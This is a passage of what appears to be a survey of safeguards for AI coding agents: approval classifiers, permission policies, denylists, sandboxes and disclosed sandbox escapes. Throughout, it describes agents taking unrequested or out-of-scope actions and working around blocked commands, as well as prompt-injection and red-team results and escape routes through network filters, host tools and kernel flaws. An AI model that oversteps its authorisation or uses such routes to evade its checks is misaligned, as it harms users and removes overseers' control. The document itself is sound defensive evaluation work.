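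*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar drift in ordinary work, among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews in which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. These are observational data, so better code from the agents could account for some of the shift. The reviewers also took longer as they gained experience, which carelessness alone would not explain.

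Testers in Anthropic's experiment were probably less careful than they would be at work, because they had no code or data of their own to lose and could reasonably assume that nothing in a vendor's test environment mattered. Anthropic also had a stake in the result, which it published while announcing that auto mode would become the default. Every swapped command was dangerous, so the experiment measured only how often dangerous commands were missed, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

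Still, developers don't seem to be very careful in their own projects either. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, though most of those are presumably for harmless commands. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 201 developers. Even among those who said they checked all or most of an agent's code with care, 61% often let one or more kinds of action through without looking closely.

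### What a person adds to the classifier

Anthropic also published how often only one of the two caught the dangerous command. The classifier alone blocked 800 and the testers alone blocked 6. Subtraction gives the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the classifier or a person could stop a command, together they would have blocked 943, or 89.6%. The classifier alone blocked 89.0%, so adding a person would have gained about half a percentage point.

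The testers also caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. If their failures had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. Even then, the combined catch rate would have been only 90.5%, so the overlap in failures matters less than how little the testers caught overall.

The calculation combines separate decisions, but a team using both a person and a classifier would have to choose which reviews first. If the person reviews everything the classifier allows, they would face almost as many prompts as before, with the same loss of attention, because nearly all of an agent's actions are harmless and pass the classifier. If the person reviews only what the classifier flags, the prompts become rare, but the person can only overrule those flags and can't catch anything the classifier missed.

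In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested that second arrangement on people who don't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a pass to an airport lounge. For 44 participants, a model screened the actions first and referred 10 to them, including all 7 that went too far. These participants approved 46% of those seven. Another 34 participants decided on all 18 actions themselves and approved 40% of the same seven.

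The model detected every unrequested action, but protection was no better because people made the final decision. If the model's flags had been final, they would have blocked all 7 unrequested actions, but also 3 of the 11 actions that the task required.

A third group of 35 wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decisions, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the assistant's overreach than the people who decided on each action individually. Some of the third group's approvals may not have been mistakes, since a participant might have been glad of unrequested $12 travel insurance, but a developer would not welcome the unrequested deletion of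 a production database.

Yan's participants were far more vigilant than Anthropic's testers. They read plain descriptions instead of shell commands, and they should have refused more than a third of the day's actions, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. People may refuse more readily when refusal is a normal part of the job. Claude Code users, for instance, reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of requests for single actions, although a developer can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

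Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems. The results don't support or contradict this advice, because neither experiment tested an expert who reviews a few important actions with enough time and context to understand them.

### How Claude Code's classifier decides

Many actions never reach the classifier. As Anthropic explained in March, Claude Code automatically allows tools that only read or search, and anything the user's narrow rules permit. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because developers can review them through version control. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as a rule that allows any Python script, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the check.

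For each action, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code withholds two other parts of the conversation:

- **The agent's own prose.** An agent can produce a persuasive justification, for example that the user implicitly approved a deletion earlier. Anthropic wants the classifier to judge the action without the argument for it.
- **Tool outputs.** These are where prompt injections usually arrive. If a tampered file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address, the classifier never reads the file. It receives only the attempt to send them, which nothing in the user's request explains.

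The classifier did worse on overeager actions when Anthropic included both. When it received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The agent has to read tool outputs, so a separate detector scans them first and adds a warning to anything that looks like an injection. An attack must then get past the detector, get the agent to follow it, and lead to an action that a classifier approves without ever receiving the attacker's text. This follows the principle that layers should have different weaknesses, though all three layers are models from one company.

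The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no filter, instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model reviews the same information again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and tells it to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user for input.

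Anthropic measured the quick filter and the full process on three sets of actions in March 2026:

| | False alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, which makes auto mode bearable to use. But it also lets through some dangerous actions that the quick filter had caught. More than half of the overeager actions that auto mode misses get through this way.

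The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A developer who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not clearly agreed to overwrite the branch's shared history, but the classifier tended to treat such requests as permission. Anthropic hadn't found a change to the classifier's instructions that fixed this without doing more harm than good.

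*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-review, a mode in OpenAI's Codex in which a classifier reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox. In an example from internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 of those 7 cases, so a person had to step in 3 times instead of 720. In tests with synthetic cases, Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee security and can't be relied on against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

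### Requests that leave the limits unsaid

Misjudged consent is a much larger problem when the user's request is vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) was the first independent test of auto mode. It used 128 operations tasks that deliberately left the permitted targets or the acceptable risk unclear. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. One reason was that 36.8% of actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't check. But even among the 160 actions it did check, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues see no contradiction with Anthropic's figure of 17%, and attribute the gap to the different workload.

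In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues gave the same tasks to newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and to another coding agent, Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). Claude Code's classifier approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's 93% and Qwen Code's 80%. The classifiers were about as likely to block an authorised action as an unauthorised one.

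In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this limit. The agent tries to delete a colleague's files as well, and the classifier approves. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in the experiment, 132 broke a rule that wasn't in the request or anything else the agent had read. A careful human reviewer with the same information might have approved many of them too.

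Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated the limits, for example that the agent may delete only files in a certain environment that belong to a certain user. They showed the classifiers exactly the same actions again:

| | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
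| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The added sentence reduced both kinds of error, whereas a classifier can usually reduce one only by increasing the other. Both fell because the sentence supplied information instead of making the classifier stricter. Stating the limits helped the agents even more. When they repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

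Using a stronger model did not make up for a lack of clear limits. It didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the reasoning stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. The same change raised false alarms from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 legitimate actions. The classifier's answers also varied between runs. In three runs on the same 24 actions, Claude Code's default model missed 13, 10 and 16.

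Two kinds of error remained after Yang and colleagues stated the limits. Codex's classifier rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. Of 30 actions it rated as poorly authorised and medium risk, it approved 16, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible. Limited damage may be a good reason to worry less about an action, but it doesn't mean the user has authorised it.

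The other error comes from withholding tool outputs. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the result of an earlier search. In a test across nine models, classifiers given the limits but not the search results missed 60% of wrongful cancellations, compared with 4% when they also had the results. Anthropic accepted this kind of error in exchange for resistance to prompt injection. It has since partly avoided the trade-off by giving the classifier selected facts, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

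Yang and colleagues wrote their limits from the benchmark's answer key, so the limits were always correct and complete. Real users would have to think of them in advance, and most of Yan's participants preferred to decide later. The experiment also involved no attackers.

### Tests with deliberate attacks

Anthropic arranged two outside tests of how auto mode handles attacks. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that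 the old one had caught.

Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the unseen attacks is better evidence, since the combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had worked on. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) identifies problems that such tuning doesn't settle. One is when the classifier should flag a risky change. Flagging it when the agent writes it may block a lot of harmless work, but waiting until the agent runs or publishes it leaves fewer chances to step in. Another is how to get informed consent from someone whose agent will be working for days.

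Anthropic commissioned the other test from Trajectory Labs, which tried prompt injections on the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. The test used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, each run ten times. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the loss of sensitive data.

| | Attacks that succeeded with automatic approval | Attacks that succeeded with approval switched off |
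|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The table provides a good deal of evidence about the models but very little about Claude Code's classifier, which had almost no attacks left to stop. In Codex, attacks succeeded less than a third as often with Auto-review as without it. But switching to full access removes the sandbox as well as the reviewer, so the difference can't be attributed to Auto-review alone.

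The comparison between the companies has several weaknesses. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both agents, which left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The attacks had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they were new to every model in the table, and nobody adapted them to the defences under test.

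We also learn less from ten runs of one scenario than from ten different scenarios. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample of such attacks, seeing zero successes would still be compatible with about 4% of all such attacks working.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study still got through. He also asks for more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He doubts that any classifier could recognise a malicious package when the agent is following a project's instructions to use it, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

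Less than three weeks later, Johann Rehberger, an experienced prompt injection researcher, reported such an attack. He says it succeeded against auto mode 80% of the time, according to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026). In a few cases, auto mode blocked the agent's own attempt to stop the harmful code. One researcher's attack doesn't establish a failure rate for ordinary use, but it shows that a score of zero on attacks tuned for an older model is weak evidence of protection against an attack designed for the current defences.

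### When the user passes on the attacker's instruction

Neither user approval nor a classifier helps much when an attacker deceives the user. In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, for example, Claude Code leaked cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. An approval prompt would have gone to the employee the attacker had fooled, and a classifier would have found the instruction in that employee's own message. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

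Since then, Anthropic has changed the rules so that the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to outside services, even at the user's request. This is the right change for this case because the user's apparent consent no longer matters. But the classifier still has to detect the leak, and a deceived user can switch to another mode or run the command by hand.

Limits on network and file access would have worked whatever the employee believed. Anthropic therefore describes the classifier as a layer of defence to use inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for the sandbox. But a deceived user could also approve running a command outside Claude Code's sandbox, so an administrator who wants to protect against this kind of phishing has to disable that option.

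## Experiments on permission rules enforced outside the model

An administrator who disables that option sets a permission rule, which ordinary code enforces. A persuasive prompt can't change the rule, but a rule strict enough to stop an attack may also stop legitimate work.

### From a proposed tool call to a decision

When the model requests a tool call, the harness can pause and have a policy engine check it. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes how this works in Open Agent Passport, an open specification for such checks. Each agent has a passport, which is a signed list of its permissions and limits. The engine checks four things in order:

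1. The passport is valid and active.
2. The passport includes this kind of action.
3. A policy exists for this kind of action, and the agent meets the policy's identity requirements.
4. The details of the call, such as an amount or a recipient, break none of the policy's rules.

If any check fails, the harness doesn't run the tool and can return the reason to the agent. It also blocks the call if the engine is unavailable. The decision doesn't involve a model. The check took a median of 53 milliseconds on the provider's servers, excluding network time.

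A sandbox is still needed to control what a test suite does once it is running. Open Agent Passport also checks each call separately, so several permitted calls can together do something the policy's author wanted to prevent.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, gives an example of a policy for a small coding task. The agent has to add a timeout setting to a program's interface code and pass it on to the serialization code, which converts data into a form that can be stored or sent:

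| When | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| From the start | Read and change the interface code and its test file, and run that test |
| On request | Read and change the serialization code, and read its tests |
| After the tests pass or the subtask ends | Only what it could do at the start |
| Never | Read the packaging notes, change the list of required packages or contact any network address |

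The agent starts on the interface code. If it tries to read the packaging notes, the system refuses. When it asks for the serialization code, the request matches a rule, so the system grants access and the agent makes its edit. The system then runs the tests, and when they pass it withdraws the extra access. The agent can't extend its access by claiming it still has work to do, and announcing that it has finished doesn't end the subtask.

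### Attacks on Open Agent Passport

Open Agent Passport's best-known result is a fall in attack success from 74.6% to 0% in a public game where people tried to talk an AI banking agent into transferring money. At the easiest level, the policy let the agent pay anyone, and 588 of 788 attempts succeeded. At the hardest level, the agent had no permission to make payments, and none of 879 attempts succeeded. This shows that the engine enforced its policy. But an agent that can't pay anyone is useless for banking, so the comparison provides little evidence about a policy that a bank might actually use.

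*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a later and much fairer test, which replayed 4,371 attacks from the game against 14 models, with and without the policy check. At three levels, the policy allowed payments only to between one and three approved recipients. Without the check, money went to an unapproved recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs. With the check, this happened in none of 69,297 runs, and approved payments still went through in 25,370 of them.

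The check worked, but it had fewer payments to stop than the first result suggests. Without it, the models paid an unapproved recipient in only 0.18% of runs, for a total of 140 payments. Almost half of these came from attacks that one participant wrote in a single session, so the rate could easily be different with another group of attackers.

Every payment request in the test came from an attack, so Uchibeke could not measure how many legitimate payments the policy would block. The test also doesn't show that the approved payments were legitimate, because an attacker may have persuaded the agent to pay an approved recipient for a false reason. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the system. Neither test involved coding.

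*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) tested permission checks on agents' tool calls and found that they could not detect sensitive content in an ordinary message to an authorised destination. Similarly, a coding agent's permission rules can't detect a back door in a branch the agent is allowed to change. The paper also found that strict permissions could block harmless variations in how a model phrased a call.

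### Permissions based on a tool server's code

Someone has to write a policy for every tool. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to do much of this work for tool servers, which often run with all of the user's access. The model reads a server's source code and documentation and lists the general permissions the server needs, such as reading files or using the network. When the server runs, the user narrows these permissions to particular folders and addresses, and a container enforces them.

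Bühler and colleagues sent lists of permissions for 96 popular servers to the servers' developers, and report that 80.9% were correct. That figure is based on only 21 lists, of which developers accepted 17. Developers of another 71 servers didn't reply, and 4 lists were still under discussion.

A second comparison provides better evidence. Two of the researchers wrote their own permission lists for 48 servers, which required 816 yes-or-no decisions. The model's lists matched theirs on 787. In 23 of the 29 mismatches, the model left out a permission they had included, and in the other 6 it added one. A missing permission could break a server's normal functions, but Bühler and colleagues didn't measure how many ordinary tasks would fail.

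AgentBound was also tested against malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped the attacks on two of four servers in the first collection and six of ten in the second, plus part of a seventh. The attacks it missed either targeted the model instead of the computer or stayed within the server's permissions. The container added roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seconds when a server started and less than a millisecond to each later operation.

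### Permissions that end with a subtask

AgentBound's permissions last as long as the server runs. PORTICO, the system behind the timeout example, withdraws access when the agent no longer needs it. Santos-Grueiro compared it with a version that granted the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it. In all ten runs with each version, the agent finished its task and then tried to use the extra access again. PORTICO refused every time, and the other version allowed it every time. Six further cases, involving file changes, Git and network connections, gave the same result. These tests show that withdrawal works, but they don't measure how often leftover access leads to harm.

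PORTICO did block or delay some legitimate work. On 37 coding tasks that needed access beyond the starting permissions, each run five times, the results were:

| Permissions | Runs completed |
|---|---|
| Fixed allowlist for every task | 180 of 185 |
| PORTICO with access on request | 161 of 185 |
| PORTICO with starting permissions only | 21% |

When the agent could ask for more access, it completed most of the work that narrow starting permissions had prevented. Causes of the remaining failures included rules that granted too little access and inconsistent model behaviour. In some runs with the fixed allowlist, the agent exceeded the task's limits, which it never did with PORTICO.

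Withdrawing access reduced task completion more in a supplementary test on real Python projects. PORTICO completed 31 of 42 combinations of task and model, while a version that never withdrew access completed all 42. Some policies ended access too early or gave the agent no way to regain it, and some models didn't request it again.

### What strict rules cost in ordinary work

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured this drawback on a larger scale. They gave 89 command-line tasks to 12 coding agents, each a model with its own harness, and ran every task three times under each set of restrictions. The strictest set removed administrator rights, made system folders read-only and limited network access to 205 approved domains plus the address of the agent's own provider. Linux enforced the restrictions, and the researchers did not tell the agents about them.

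Under the strictest rules, the success rate fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, depending on the agent, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the rules forbade. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Removing administrator rights alone lowered it to 66.9%, which accounts for most of that loss.

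The drop in the agents' success rate was also predictable. Before testing the agents, Davidovich and colleagues ran each task's standard solution under the strictest rules. The agents did almost as well as before on the 50 tasks where it still worked. On 32 others, where the standard solution failed but another was possible, their success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A team could similarly run its existing builds and tests under a new policy before applying it to an agent.

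The agents seldom gave up early when the rules blocked them. In a close study of two tasks, nearly all the extra work went into building an alternative to the blocked step, for example by compiling a tool from source. Telling the agents the rules might have reduced the wasted effort. The study measured only the extra work the restrictions caused, not how much security they provided.

Blocking also does not help when an agent refuses or mishandles a request its user is entitled to make. *SudoBench* (2026), a test of whether agents respect who may authorise what, supports using a program to enforce any prohibition that a program can check, and leaves failures on authorised requests to better model training.

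### Why lists of forbidden commands are incomplete

An agent that keeps looking for alternatives may get around a denylist. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, the source of the fragility figure cited in Rashidi's survey, Chen and Lin (2026) collected 1,709 denylists from GitHub projects that used the coding agents Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. For each list, they identified the file operations it blocked, such as reading or deleting certain files, and checked in a sandbox whether any other command on a standard Linux system could do the same thing.

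Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists meant to block an operation were incomplete, depending on the type of operation. A list's author would have had to add 217 commands on average to block file reading completely, and 54 to block deletion. Chen and Lin consider these figures minimums because their method may have missed some commands. They didn't study network operations.

They inferred each author's aim from the rules on the list, so they would count a list as incomplete even if its author meant only to catch a common accident. But a denylist may not be enough even for that, because an agent that is only trying to be helpful may respond to a blocked command by finding another with the same effect.

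Forgetting a command does less harm on an allowlist than on a denylist, but an allowlist can still permit too much. Chen and Lin found that commands with several uses got past more denylists than commands with only one, possibly because people had left them off to keep them available for legitimate work. Anyone writing an allowlist would have the same reason to include them. Restricting access to sensitive files is safer, because if the operating system won't let the agent's processes open a password file, it doesn't matter which command they use.

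### Whether models can choose their own permissions

An agent could save its user the work of writing rules by listing the permissions it needs before it starts. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes AuthBench, a benchmark that tested this ability in ten leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models left out some necessary access and granted some that was unnecessary. They did worse when requests were incomplete or emphasised convenience, which is common in real requests.

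Models also choose unnecessarily powerful tools. In another test in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, the GPT-5.1 agent used the command line in 4 of 10 runs of a task that needed only its tools for reading and writing files. The simplest remedy is not to offer the command line for such a task. Training can also help. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning* cites a method that made models less likely to choose excessive privileges without reducing their general ability to use tools.

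AgentBound's model did better, perhaps because its task was easier. A server's source code shows fairly clearly whether it uses the network, whereas a request to fix a failing test doesn't show which files the repair will involve. Judged against the researchers' lists, most of the model's errors were missing permissions, but the server developers who replied didn't report any missing, and some objected to unnecessary ones.

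A team can test whether a permission is necessary by removing it. *Aletheia* (2026) does this for the rule files that coding agents read in a repository, which an attacker could alter to make the agent request more permissions than it needs. It removes one permission at a time, reruns the task in a sandbox, and flags the permission as unnecessary if the result still passes the tests. The evidence is direct but applies only to the task that was run, and each permission requires another run.

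### Undoing what the rules let through

Even good rules let some mistakes through, so several designs include a way to undo them. The system saves a snapshot before the agent acts and restores it if the result is bad. Copying the whole sandbox before every step would take too long. DeltaBox, a system Rashidi surveys, saves only what has changed since the last snapshot, so saving or restoring takes less than ten milliseconds, which is fast enough to take a snapshot before every command.

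Another design in the survey groups an agent's actions into transactions, as databases do, so that each group takes effect completely or not at all. In its designers' own evaluation, it intercepted every high-risk command and reversed every failed transaction. This result shows that the mechanism works on the cases its designers planned for. YoloFS, a file system for agents, also uses staged changes and snapshots.

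Undoing works best for mistakes inside the sandbox, such as a deleted folder or a broken configuration. It can also justify broader permissions in the sandbox, because errors there are easy to reverse. But someone has to notice the error, and restoring an old snapshot may discard good work done since.

Restoring a snapshot cannot undo the leak of a password, the sending of an email, or the installation of a malicious package by other people. Actions with these effects, like changes to a remote database, have to be checked before they happen. A team can let its agent edit and test freely in a sandbox that can be restored, and require a separate decision before the agent sends or publishes anything or changes production.

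### What the experiments rarely test

Like the mechanisms in Rashidi's survey, nearly all these experiments depend on the policy's author being honest and accurate. PORTICO, for instance, had zero violations partly because the same policy both controlled the agent and defined what counted as a violation. When Santos-Grueiro deliberately put a wrong permission into a policy, PORTICO enforced it. He didn't measure how long policies take to write or whether two people would write the same one.

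It is also unclear how permission rules compare with sandboxes. Rashidi found that none of the survey's five papers on isolation or six on access control tested the two approaches against each other on a shared benchmark. *Lingering Authority* is a partial exception. In 17 scenarios designed to tempt an agent outside its task, the agent broke the policy in 86% of runs in a simple sandbox and in none with PORTICO. But the sandbox had no information about the task, so the result doesn't show how a well-configured sandbox would perform, or how much PORTICO would add to one.

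The experiments provide even less evidence about overeager actions. Rashidi describes a study of about 7,500 runs in which agents received harmless requests. When the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to do, Claude Code took no out-of-scope actions. When the researchers removed that statement, it took such actions in 17.1% of runs. Yang and colleagues later found, similarly, that agents stopped proposing out-of-scope actions once the request stated the limits.

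None of the access-control papers in the survey tested their rules against unrequested actions. Permission rules might not catch many of them, because every unrequested step in this study was within the agent's permissions. To test this, researchers would have to give agents ordinary, loosely worded tasks under each kind of policy, then count the unrequested actions that got through and the legitimate tasks that didn't get done.

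## What disclosed flaws and hacking contests show about the boundaries

In most of the experiments on permission rules, researchers tested a defence under conditions they had designed. Finished products also face outsiders who look for conditions the designers overlooked. Between mid-2025 and October 2026, outside researchers reported flaws in at least six coding agents and in several of the sandboxes that confine them. These flaws can be grouped by which boundary failed.

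### Settings read before the user trusts a folder

When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether to trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let a project take effect before the developer answered. Rashidi describes two flaws of this kind. One, fixed in version 1.0.111, let an untrusted project run code on the developer's computer. The other, fixed in version 2.0.65, could leak data, including the developer's Anthropic API keys.

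Claude Code read a project's settings at startup, before the developer had accepted the trust prompt. The prompt worked, but it came too late to protect someone who had opened a stranger's code to review it. Each time, Anthropic fixed the flaw by making Claude Code wait for the developer to accept the prompt before reading the settings. Anthropic now advises anyone building a similar tool to treat opening a project or loading its settings like a request from the internet.

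### Programs outside the sandbox that trust files inside it

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven flaws that the security company Pillar found in Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent didn't have to break its sandbox, because a trusted program outside the sandbox, such as an editor extension, later used the developer's full rights to act on files the agent was allowed to write.

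Cursor already blocked writes to some files of this kind, such as Git hooks, but its rules identified Git's settings by their location and missed some of them. Other causes resemble the problems that Chen and Lin found in command lists. Antigravity's macOS sandbox allowed everything it did not explicitly forbid, and Codex approved certain commands by name without checking what their options could do. Three of the agents could also reach Docker's service on the host, which had far more access than they did.

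Five of the seven flaws now have fixes. Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but downgraded them because it considered the flaws hard to exploit. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* also reports the downgrade.

These cases show that the blast radius includes anything the agent can write that a program on the host later trusts. Cohen and colleagues recommend running those programs under the agent's restrictions where possible, and asking for approval when an agent changes a file that can trigger one. Returning the agent's work as a patch also helps, because someone can check the changes before any program on the host reads them. Pillar sells software that monitors the handover from agent to host, so it has an interest in calling sandboxes insufficient, but the vendors' fixes confirm that the problems were real.

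### Network filters and plugin versions

Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a service for running code in isolation. The security company AIR found that an agent could get data to an unapproved server through an approved one. The sandbox never contacted the unapproved server directly, so its traffic looked normal. When AIR published the flaw in October 2026, Vercel had no fix and had told AIR it needed time to find one. AIR knew of no attack that had used the flaw but couldn't rule one out.

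As in the Claude Cowork case, the filter checked a connection's first destination but not where the data ended up. A short allowlist therefore doesn't make it safe to leave secrets in a sandbox.

In September 2026, The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* described a weakness in how four competing agents pin plugin versions. If pinning fails, a plugin can change after a developer has approved it. Using two of these agents to check each other would not have protected a team against this flaw, because both agents had it.

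### Shared kernels and container runtimes

Docker and many other tools start containers with a program called runc. Rashidi describes a 2024 runc flaw, since fixed, that exposed the host's files to a malicious container. In November 2025, runc's developers announced and fixed three more flaws that could let a container affect its host. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) classifies 13 of the 16 flaws in runc's public record as escapes. Containers are especially prone to escapes because they share the host's kernel, so a mistake in setting one up can expose the host directly. Rashidi also cites a benchmark in which capable frontier models could escape containers with known weaknesses.

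A virtual machine's separate kernel can have flaws too. In July 2026, the company Accomplish AI disclosed a flaw in Claude Cowork on macOS. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, Cowork's virtual machine had write access to the Mac's file system, which only the virtual machine's administrator account was supposed to use. A flaw in the Linux kernel let an agent bypass that restriction and reach anything the logged-in user could, including SSH keys and cloud credentials.

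Accomplish AI estimated that the flaw had exposed about 500,000 users. The OECD's *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (2026) states that Anthropic has addressed the flaw. Two months earlier, Anthropic had written that the virtual machine could access only the user's chosen folder and a folder of Claude settings. That was true only of an agent without administrator rights. If the virtual machine had been connected only to those two folders, the same kernel flaw would have exposed far less.

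### Coding agents at Pwn2Own Berlin

At Pwn2Own, a hacking contest run by Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, researchers win prizes for demonstrating unknown flaws on stage. The May 2026 contest in Berlin added a category for coding agents. According to *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026), an entry had to start from something an attacker could control, such as a web page, a repository or a media file, and reach the agent through a common use of it.

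The rules excluded tricking a model into producing forbidden text unless this crossed a security boundary. They also excluded flaws that appear only when the user switches off permission checks, and misleading displays unrelated to permission prompts. A successful entry therefore showed a fault in the product around the model, in a mode that was supposed to be protected. The Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026 New Targets and Categories* keeps the same category and exclusions for a later contest.

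Contestants made eleven attempts, and ten worked:

| Target | Attempts | Worked with a new flaw | Worked with a known flaw | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Cursor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Desktop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every attempt to hack Claude Code succeeded, although it has the best result in the column for new flaws. A flaw counted as known rather than new if the vendor had already heard of it or an earlier contestant had used it, and a random draw decided who went first.

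Compass Security's results show how much the order of the draw matters. Childs (2026) reports in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* that the team's researchers won $40,000 on the first day for a new flaw in Codex. Childs's results for the second day show that they won $15,000 for breaking Cursor. On the third day, they also broke Claude Code, but Childs records that an earlier contestant had already used the same flaw. With a different draw, the table could have shown a new flaw in Claude Code.

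The organisers haven't yet published technical details, because vendors first get time to fix the flaws. But Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) describes two causes shared by all three coding tools. The agents rely on ordinary developer tools that have gained powerful features over the years, and the agents ask users to accept risks they may be unable to judge. Pillar's findings point to the first cause, and Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts is consistent with the second.

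Contestants also attacked some of the technology used to isolate programs. They twice broke NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics processors, and once broke VMware ESXi, a long-established hypervisor. The organisers offered $100,000 for an escape from Firecracker, but the results list no attempt on it. That could mean Firecracker is hard to break, or that nobody with a working attack got a place in the contest.

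### A comparison of five sandbox products

Andronchik and Lokhmakov's May 2026 study compares five products for running AI-written code. It distinguishes each product from its engine, the underlying software that isolates the code. It uses six measures: how much of the kernel a program can reach, what the program can learn about the host, whether operators can add further protections, the engine's record of flaws, how quickly fixes arrive, and how thoroughly developers test the engine with automatically generated input.

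| Product and engine | Risky kernel features within reach, of 14 | Checks that revealed host details, of 28 | Engine flaws in two years (escape class) | Engine version in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | 5 | 2 | 3 (0) | Current |
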